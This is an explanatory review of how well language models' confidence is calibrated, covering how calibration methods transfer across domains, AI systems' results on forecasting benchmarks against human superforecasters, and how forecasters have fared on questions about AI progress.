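Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, argue that a model shouldn't have to learn mathematics and calibration through the same updates, because the two goals can interfere with each other. Their method, CoCal, trains a small neural network alongside the language model Qwen3-8B, which is itself training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The small network learns to use the language model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to predict whether the answer is right. The researchers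 then applied the small network to five sets of factual questions without further training.

| Source of confidence | ECE on mathematics | ECE on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model, without calibration training | 34 | 61 |
| Stated, trained by reinforcement learning (RLCR) | 11 | 35 |
| Stated, trained by reinforcement learning (DCPO) | 14 | 48 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 13 | 32 |
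| Separate predictor, trained afterwards | 12 | 18 |
| CoCal | 10 | 10 |

The trained methods were within 4 points of each other on mathematics but up to 38 points apart on factual questions. The predictor trained afterwards had the same design as CoCal and was trained on as many answers, but all of those answers came from the finished model. CoCal's training data also included mistakes the model made earlier in its training. Ni and colleagues think this wider range of examples may be why CoCal transfers better.

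CoCal's confidence was lower on harder questions. The model got 64% of the mathematics questions right but only about a third of the questions in two of the factual sets, where CoCal's average confidence was within 4 points of accuracy. On a third factual set, where the model did better, CoCal's average confidence was 13 points too low. Its resolution dropped from about 90% on mathematics to 73% on the factual questions (using a slightly different training target).

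Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, got a very different result with linear predictors trained on hidden states to estimate, before a model answers, whether it will be right. The study tested five open models on three datasets each for factual recall, logic and mathematics. Predictors trained on one kind of task helped on other datasets of the same kind, with an average ECE of 25 to 31 points after 500 training examples. On a different kind of task, the average ECE was 55 to 63 points, and more training examples did not reliably reduce it.

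An error that large is worse than always predicting 50%. That would have given an ECE of at most 15 points, because Kale had balanced the datasets so that between 35% and 65% of answers were right. The hidden states for a new kind of task may be so unlike those in training that a linear predictor returns extreme values.

Differences between the two studies could explain why only CoCal transferred. CoCal uses the model's states after it has answered, while Kale's predictors used only the question. CoCal also learned from several attempts at each of tens of thousands of problems, while Kale's predictors had at most 500 examples. In addition, Ni and colleagues tested transfer only from mathematics to facts. Kadavath and colleagues found partial transfer in 2022, a result between CoCal's success and the failure of Kale's predictors.

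A predictor can also use token probabilities instead of hidden states. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) studied AI agents, which work through a task in steps and use tools such as web search. They summarised each run in 48 numbers, such as how confident the model was in its words in the last step and how much this changed between steps. A logistic regression then used these numbers to estimate the probability that the agent had succeeded.

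A version fitted on seven pooled datasets had an ECE of 11.8 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants which was not among the seven. The best version fitted on GAIA itself had an ECE of 14.2. Versions fitted on a single kind of task had errors of about 26 points, so pooling helped a lot. By other measures, however, the version fitted on GAIA was better. Its Brier score was 0.233, compared with 0.245 for the pooled version, which is barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

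### Borrowing a correction from another domain

Recalibration rules have only one or two numbers to fit, so they are easy to apply in a new domain, but they don't adjust when the questions change. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this on language models that judge other models' answers. Eight judges gave the probability that each answer was right in eight domains, including mathematics, programming, summaries and trick questions. The researchers fitted rules in one domain and applied them in each of the others, for a total of 448 transfers.

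The average Brier score before any correction was 0.414.

| Rule | Fitted on | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

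Temperature scaling uses the recalibration formula with a, the overall shift, fixed at zero, while Platt scaling also fits a. Fitting a seems to be why Platt scaling transfers poorly to a new domain, because a depends heavily on how often answers were right in the old one. In a fifth of the Platt fits, b, the scaling factor, was close to zero, so the formula gave almost every answer the same probability, roughly the share that had been right in the old domain.

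Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so even the best rule did little more than remove the judges' misplaced confidence. Each test also had only 24 questions, so some of the failures must be due to chance.

Corrections fitted in one domain and applied to another did more harm to better judges. With four stronger models, Platt scaling from another domain made 55% of transfers worse and raised the average Brier score (lower is better). It also did harm on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best uncorrected score, 0.232. Fitting the same rule on 16 answers from the new domain improved Sonnet's score by 0.052 and never made it worse. Sonnet is only one judge, but the pattern makes sense, because a correction from another domain can do more harm to a judge with little overconfidence.

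Afrin and Shihab also tried to improve the failed transfers by giving more weight to old questions that resembled the new ones, which in theory corrects for a change in the mix of questions. It made no difference. A simple classifier could almost always identify which domain a question came from, so hardly any of the old questions resembled the new ones. The method worked on artificial domains that they built to overlap.

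Even within mathematics, a calibration correction can transfer from one set of problems to another but not back. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) fitted recalibration rules on three sets of mathematics problems of varying difficulty. About 50 examples were often enough to improve calibration on the same set, but transfer between sets, and between models, was often asymmetric.

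A difference in difficulty alone can produce such an asymmetry. Suppose a model always says 95%, and is right 85% of the time on easy problems and 55% on hard ones. A correction fitted on the easy problems lowers 95% to 85%, which cuts the model's overconfidence on the hard ones from 40 points to 30. A correction fitted on the hard problems lowers 95% to 55%, and the model goes from 10 points overconfident on the easy ones to 30 points underconfident. So a correction that is too small for the new task is safer than one that is too large.

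Platt scaling can also correct confidence that a model expresses in words, such as "I believe" or "probably". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer would sound to a reader, adjust that estimate with Platt scaling, and have a language model reword the answer to match. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions from the dataset used to fit the adjustment. If the adjustment is wrong for a new domain, the reworded answers will be miscalibrated too.

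A correction can improve the probabilities while making decisions worse. Afrin and Shihab imagined a system that accepts any answer the judge rates at 50% or more. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 50%, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. By their measure of loss, which also penalises failing to decide, the system did worse than with the original scores, so changing the probabilities also means reconsidering the threshold.

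### Does similarity between tasks explain the results?

Calibration training seems to transfer best when the old and new tasks need similar reasoning and have answers in a similar format, or when the training data mixes several kinds of task. *Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) makes the strongest case that the type of reasoning matters. It divides tasks into those where the model has to reason its way to an answer and those where it has to find or copy information.

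Within each family of tasks, confidence training on some tasks carried over to others. Among reasoning tasks, this training often improved calibration without lowering accuracy. The models also began to check their own work and to vary the length of their reasoning with their confidence. Training across the two families made both calibration and accuracy worse.

The proposed explanation is that confidence reflects a different kind of uncertainty in each family. For a proof, the uncertainty is about the model's reasoning, and for a quotation, it is about whether the model found the right passage. When the researchers split confidence into these two kinds of uncertainty, ordinary fine-tuning carried over between the families again.

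This account fits Kale's results but only some of Zhang and colleagues'. Each row of the table below shows a predictor fitted on one set of agent tasks and applied to another, alongside a predictor fitted directly on the new tasks. Resolution is again how often a success gets a higher probability than a failure.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if fitted directly | Resolution | Resolution if fitted directly |
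|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 7.0 | 8.2 | 73% | 73% |
| Short factual questions | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.4 | 10.2 | 63% | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro | Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 2.8 | 5.5 | 69% | 67% |
| MMLU-Pro | Mathematics (MATH500) | 8.1 | 4.8 | 79% | 82% |
| MMLU-Pro | *Humanity's Last Exam* | 50.4 | 3.1 | 65% | 64% |

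The first two rows fit the idea that transfer depends on similar reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success on the yes/no questions to format, because those questions, like MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, have short answers from a fixed list.

The 50-point error in the last row is surprising, because MMLU-Pro and *Humanity's Last Exam* both consist of hard academic questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the exam needs a different sort of reasoning. If that were the main problem, the predictor should also have been bad at telling successes from failures, but it did this as well as a predictor fitted on the exam itself.

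A difference in difficulty explains the failure better. The Brier scores imply that the agent got only about 10% of the exam questions right. The transferred predictor's Brier score was 0.349, compared with 0.090 for the one fitted directly. Overconfidence of 50 percentage points on every question would add about 0.25, nearly the whole difference. The predictor apparently ranked the answers as well as could be expected but gave them all probabilities suited to a much easier test.

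Some results from Steyvers and colleagues pose the opposite puzzle, because training carried over between tasks that have little in common. They also trained GPT-4.1-mini on each dataset separately, which gave these ECEs.

| Trained on | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 75 | 41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| TriviaQA | 20 | 38 | 8 |

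Training on school mathematics cut the calibration error on trivia from 41 points to 10, although the two tasks differ in both reasoning and format. (Trivia answered from memory may not count as a find-and-copy task, since there is no passage to copy from.) Lower confidence can account for this drop. Before training, the model was right about half the time on these questions but stated about 90% confidence, so it only had to learn from the mathematics to state much lower confidence. Its resolution on trivia did not improve, and if anything fell slightly, from 75% to 71%.

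The researchers' choice of questions also favoured this result. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right 84% of the time on the full set of trivia questions, but the researchers left out many of the questions it answered consistently. This made the test much harder, so a model that had become more cautious was bound to look better calibrated. On the full set, the same caution might have made it underconfident.

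Similarity between tasks explains resolution better in this study. GSM8K and MMLU-Pro both involve reasoning, and training on GSM8K raised resolution on MMLU-Pro from 52% to 62%, while training on MMLU-Pro raised it on GSM8K from 53% to 61%. Training on trivia left resolution on MMLU-Pro almost unchanged. It raised resolution on GSM8K, but the comparison is hard to interpret because accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%. *Confidence is Not Universal* describes this kind of damage.

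CALIBER is a clear exception. Its 30B model's resolution on trivia rose from 60% to 86% after training only on mathematics. CALIBER's models reason in writing before they answer, even on trivia, while Steyvers and colleagues' models had to give an answer and a numerical confidence rating immediately. Perhaps a model that has learned to check its reasoning for weak points can do so on any subject where it writes that reasoning down.

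Differences in difficulty can't fully explain why corrections fail to transfer either. If they did, the corrections that judges borrowed from other domains should have failed mainly where accuracy differed a lot between the two domains. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when the judges graded another model's answers. This evidence is weak, because Afrin and Shihab estimated each domain's accuracy from 16 questions. But they also use an example to show that a judge can be calibrated in one domain and miscalibrated in another even when accuracy is the same in both. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 75% chance of being right and the other half a 25% chance, and half of all answers are right in both domains. The judge could be perfectly calibrated in the first domain, while in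 the second only 25% of the answers it rates at 75% are right, and 75% of those it rates at 25% are.

They also prove that some marked answers from the new domain are necessary unless one assumes something about how the domains are related. If two domains look identical to a model, but it is right 25% of the time in one and 75% of the time in the other, any single probability it states will be at least 25 points off in one of them. Marking 16 answers, which worked so well for the judges, is little work where someone can do it, but it is impossible for questions that nobody can answer yet.

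## Does a language model's calibration extend to future events?

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as accurately as top human forecasters. Researchers know much less about how well calibrated these systems are, and have rarely compared a model's calibration on quizzes with the same model's calibration on forecasts.

The answer to a quiz question already exists, so a model's uncertainty comes only from limits in its knowledge and reasoning. A good enough model can assign 99% confidence to nearly every answer and be well calibrated. Future events also depend on things nobody can know yet, so the same model's forecasts should usually be less confident.

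### Testing on events that have already happened

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so researchers often test a model on past events that happened after its training data ended. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that such events are still in the future for the model. This method, called backtesting, works only if the outcomes don't leak to the model in some other way.

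A model's training data may run later than researchers think and include the outcomes it is asked to predict. Qwen3, the model that Chandak and colleagues trained, has no official cutoff date, and it gave inconsistent answers when they asked for one. Search engines can also leak outcomes, even when limited to pages published before a certain date, because news sites update old articles and the ranking of results can reflect later events. Karkar and Chopra (2025) limited their searches by date in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* but still had to remove some articles from after the limit. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines, and showed the model only articles from at least a month before the question's resolution date.

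Asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. A review by the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes and found a 52% gap in Brier scores.

Leaks can make a model look better calibrated as well as more accurate. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer but is right only 70% of the time when the outcome hasn't leaked. If a third of the outcomes leak and the model gets all of those right, it will be right 80% of the time overall and look perfectly calibrated.

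For this reason, Metaculus distrusts several claims that a model has beaten top humans in backtests. One system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But it was ahead only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts, and they did not recalibrate the crowd's. An informal test on other questions also did not reproduce the result.

### AI systems and top human forecasters in late 2026

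ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid most of these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, so the data are quite compatible with equal accuracy. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so their data are less compatible with equal accuracy.

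The human baseline comes from superforecasters' answers in July 2024 and is two years older than the best systems. The institute therefore has to compare forecasts on different questions by adjusting for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the tournament experiments described earlier found that teams were more accurate. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

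The human baseline in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) is more recent. Developers enter bots in a tournament every four months, and professional forecasters picked by Metaculus answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives these average scores for a team of the best bots against a team of professionals, where zero is a draw.

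| Tournament | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means the professionals gave the actual outcome roughly 22% more probability than the bots did (55% instead of 45%, say), while a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more. The summer result's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be as large as 6 points in either direction. In Metaculus's individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

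Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the site's human users. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the companies that make the bots, but he still describes these results as more like those of an exhibition than a strict head-to-head test.

All these scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the bots are as well calibrated as the professionals.

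### Question types and topics

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May 2026. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results on those questions. On market questions, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above them. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that dataset questions suit models because they reward looking up data and working out how often something has happened before, whereas market questions often need judgement about unusual events. Good Judgment replies that the two kinds overlap. For example, one market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

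The format of the question may matter too. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the bot team trailed the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51 points) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but led on numerical ones (3.47). A year earlier the bots had been far behind on all three. Metaculus warns against relying on these figures, because there were only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions.

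Karkar and Chopra report calibration by topic, which few forecasting studies do. They gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction platforms, 25 on each of six topics. The models answered first without news and then with up to ten news snippets that predated the question. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of two of the models in percentage points.

| Topic | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with news |
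|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 9 | 16 | 12 | 21 |
| Politics | 17 | 12 | 25 | 26 |
| Entertainment | 20 | 25 | 18 | 19 |
| Finance | 20 | 14 | 31 | 30 |
| Technology | 23 | 30 | 27 | 36 |
| Sports | 26 | 25 | 33 | 19 |

Without news, both models had their smallest calibration error on geopolitics and their largest on sports. But with 25 questions spread over five confidence bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 15 points. The models' agreement is also weak evidence, because they answered the same questions and an upset in one match would count against both.

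Giving models news didn't reliably improve their forecasts. One question asked whether applications for MATS, a recurring academic programme, would open in March. A model correctly predicted that they would, but when given news, it mistook MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show and predicted that they wouldn't.

The other two models' results are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40. If it had given at least 50% to every answer it chose, its score could not have been worse than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The likely explanation is that the prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence", while the scoring formula treated the confidence as the probability of yes. A model that answered no with 85% confidence would then be scored as if it had given yes an 85% chance.

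*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.19 on 83 sports questions and 0.17 on 24 election questions, but 0.36 on 19 "mentions" questions, which ask whether someone will say a particular word. The uncertainty term in Murphy's formula can't exceed 0.25, so at least 0.11 of the mentions score must be calibration error, equivalent to being about 33 percentage points off on every question. With so few questions, some of that error will be bad luck. The paper also concludes that models struggle with science and technology, but the results for Opus 4.5 include only one such question.

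*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that all the models it tested did notably better on politics than on economics. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated when it gave an event less than a 70% chance, but very overconfident above that.

### From quizzes to forecasts

The ideal test of transfer would give the same models factual and forecasting questions of similar difficulty, and score both against what turned out to be true. None of these studies does this.

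*FOReCAst*, a benchmark of 2,256 Metaculus questions, sounds as if it might. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, asked models whether events would happen, when they would happen, and how large certain quantities would be. But they scored the models' confidence against a number derived from the crowd's final forecast, not against the outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, this target is

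σ(log₂(P / 0.5))

where P is the probability that the crowd gave to what actually happened, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When the crowd was certain and right, P is 1 and the target is only 0.73. A model that was just as certain would count as 27 points overconfident. So their finding that accuracy and calibration don't consistently go together says little about calibration in the usual sense, and the models they tested, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, are small and old.

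Two separate studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which allows a rough comparison. Its ECE ranged from 3 to 11 points on the six question sets in Michael and colleagues' study, and from 20 to 36 on Karkar and Chopra's six forecasting topics. Short tests alone could account for much of the difference, and the confusion over what "confidence" means may have added to it, so these results don't show that R1 is three or four times worse calibrated on forecasts.

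Chandak and colleagues provide better evidence, though it concerns training. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model gave a short answer and a probability q that it was right. Part of its reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Like the confidence reward in CALIBER, this is highest on average when q equals the true chance of being right, r. The best possible expected reward is then r², which is only 0.0025 for an answer with a 5% chance, so the model gains little by trying unlikely answers to hard questions. They found that this reward alone discouraged exploration, while rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, so they combined the two rewards.

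The trained model matched much larger ones in accuracy and calibration on events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on several popular benchmarks unrelated to its training questions. So calibration training can carry over from forecasts to other tasks, as it did from mathematics to science and trivia in CALIBER. This doesn't show that training on quizzes would improve forecasts.

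But training a model to forecast doesn't always make it well calibrated. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers also built from Qwen3-8B and trained to forecast. The model was overconfident at every level of randomness they tried when generating its answers. A small predictor trained on the model's internal activations gave much better calibrated probabilities, so the activations contained information about which forecasts were likely to be right that the model's own confidence didn't reflect. In a larger version of the model, the answer and the confidence were mostly fixed before it began to reason. If that is typical, longer reasoning may improve calibration less on forecasts than it seems to on some other tasks.

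### Is there one bias to correct?

If bots are miscalibrated in a regular way, a simple rule should fix much of the problem. Metaculus reports that one such rule, Platt scaling, improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, using forecasts from two of its tournaments. Metaculus calls these gains small, but Platt scaling normally leaves resolution unchanged, so the entire 0.016 comes from reducing the squared calibration error. The square root of 0.016 is about 0.13, so the rule removed as much error as there would be if every forecast were 13 percentage points off.

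A rule with two numbers couldn't do this if the errors were in random directions, so the bots must have had a fairly regular bias across questions that ranged from elections to company results. Part of that bias was probably overconfidence near 0% and 100%. Among the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025, those that set a minimum and maximum for their probabilities tended to score better (a correlation of 0.48).

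It is less clear whether the bias is stable. Metaculus doesn't say in the review whether it tested the rule on the same questions it used to fit it. If it did, some improvement was guaranteed, though with 200 questions chance would contribute only about 0.002. A bigger concern is that the improvement is an average over all subjects, so the rule could help a lot on politics and do harm on sports. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling from one domain to another, the results got worse in a third of the transfers. A correction fitted to old bots may also be wrong for new ones, which are much more accurate.

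### Are the good scores borrowed from the market?

ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed out in July that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so a model could score well with hardly any forecasting ability of its own.

In August, Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price. The table uses ForecastBench's Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the difficulty-adjusted Brier score), so higher is better.

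| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models were barely better than always saying 50% until they saw the price. After seeing it they improved enormously, but would have done better still by repeating it. (These models had no access to news, so they were at a disadvantage that most competitors don't have.)

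Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The test is a little unfair to the entrants because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price they were shown. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than if they had copied the older price.

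The two exceptions, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, each beat even the newer price in a single uncorrected test. People had already singled them out before this analysis, so looking at them separately is reasonable. Both had seen market prices, and one superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Both scores therefore combine the market's skill with the forecaster's own, and the system's access to prices doesn't show that it had an unfair advantage over the superforecasters.

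The Forecasting Research Institute had disclosed much of this earlier. In its original ForecastBench paper, it reported that the top models all had access to the crowd's forecasts, and that the best model without them was less accurate. It also publishes a leaderboard that excludes models given the market price. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute replied that the newer market price is the right standard for tournament entrants because they can use tools. It's still unclear how much the leading systems rely on the price, since their developers don't publish their prompts. Dominus stresses that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove the system copied it.

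This objection applies less to the FutureEval result, because the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. But bots that search the web may still find market prices. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

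A model that copies market prices will be about as well calibrated as the market is on that subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prediction markets had an ECE of 11.7 points on politics and far less on other subjects. Political prices were too close to 50%. A model that copied them would look well calibrated on sports and underconfident on politics, without any change in its own judgement. On a question with no market, it would have no price to copy, so its record on market questions would be weak evidence of its calibration.

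### Questions that nobody has tested much

AI forecasters' track records come mainly from questions about whether something will happen by a date a few weeks or months away. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that researchers need to find out how the forecasters' success declines on other kinds of questions. His agenda draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute.

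Conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, are more useful for policy than ordinary forecasts. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on them, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a better test.

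Calibration on conditional forecasts is also slow to measure, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 25% chance, only about 100 of 400 forecasts can be scored.

Causal forecasts are harder still. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a Democratic victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. A forecaster could try to separate causation from correlation by making conditional forecasts for every combination of relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but no study has shown how well it works.

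Nobody can directly score a causal forecast about the real world, because an event such as an election happens only once. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare how often each outcome occurs with the model's probabilities. Alexander thinks the drop in performance from ordinary to causal forecasts could be similar in the game and in the real world, but nobody has yet tested this assumption about transfer between domains.

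Alexander's list also includes AI progress, which he says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year.

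## How have forecasters with good general records done on AI questions?

Forecasters with good general records have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In the best-documented tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than specialists did, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. But the errors vary by type of question, and on some measures forecasters overestimated AI progress.

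### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* swaps the two numbers.) By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four on what AI systems could do. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

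| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are presumably the probabilities that each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. If so, a well-calibrated group's figures should average about 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, such a group would average 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or less about 4% of the time. But all four questions depend on progress in language models, so they aren't independent, and these calculations overstate the evidence of poor calibration.

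The experts' forecasts were closer but also too late. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, they had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2030.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, superforecasters expected slower technological change than experts did, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on climate.

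Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Overall accuracy therefore depended heavily on questions unlike the four about AI.

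People who were more accurate on these questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero. The best short-run forecasters therefore have no shared view of these risks that readers could adopt. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions, but nobody yet knows whose long-run estimates are right. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

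### Metaculus's early record

The debate over whether good forecasters also forecast AI well began with Metaculus, whose users forecast events in many subjects. On its track record page in March 2023, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.126 on all yes-or-no questions, but 0.237 on those in one AI category. About 37% of the events in that category happened, so forecasting 37% on every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd.

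Metaculus replied that the category contained only a small part of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the crowd scored 0.207, and Metaculus's weighted combination of the forecasts scored 0.182. The crowd did better on questions with numerical answers, where it scored 0.096 on a version of the Brier score, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the permitted range.

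Metaculus also simulated how a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored with the same forecasts. Such a crowd would have done worse than the actual score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score is compatible with perfect calibration. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most.

But this kind of test can miss large calibration errors. If events given probability p happen with frequency f, the average Brier score differs from what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect by

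(1 − 2p)(f − p)

This is zero when p is 50%, whatever f is. A crowd that gave every event a 50% chance would score 0.25, the same as in the simulation, even if none of the events happened. Errors on forecasts above and below 50% can also cancel.

In a July 2021 analysis of Metaculus's AI questions, which Open Philanthropy (2023) cites, the crowd scored 0.2027 on 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would occur by a certain date. If its forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, its expected score would have been 0.2032. This makes the crowd look well calibrated but not very informative. However, its average probability was about 43%, which implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would occur, and only 11 (27%) did. Someone who knew only that 27% would occur could have scored slightly better, at 0.196, by giving that probability for every question.

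If the crowd were calibrated and the outcomes were independent, 11 or fewer of the developments would happen about 2.5% of the time. The chance is higher than that because progress in one area of AI often goes with progress in others. The low count is therefore only weak evidence that the crowd expected too many developments, but the near-perfect match in Brier scores is not evidence against this.

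The same analysis found clearer signs of overprecision on 16 numeric questions. The crowd's middle range should have contained half of the true values but contained only two. Eight results implied faster progress than the crowd expected, and the other eight slower. One forecast failed because bitcoin mining had pushed up the price of graphics cards, an influence that a forecaster thinking about AI research could easily overlook.

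### Right on average, wrong on each kind of question

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a prize tournament of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards faster or slower progress. But the crowd underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

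This is a real example of the problem with pooled records, except that the errors that cancelled out were all within AI. A larger study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found a similar problem across subject areas. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), it covered about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

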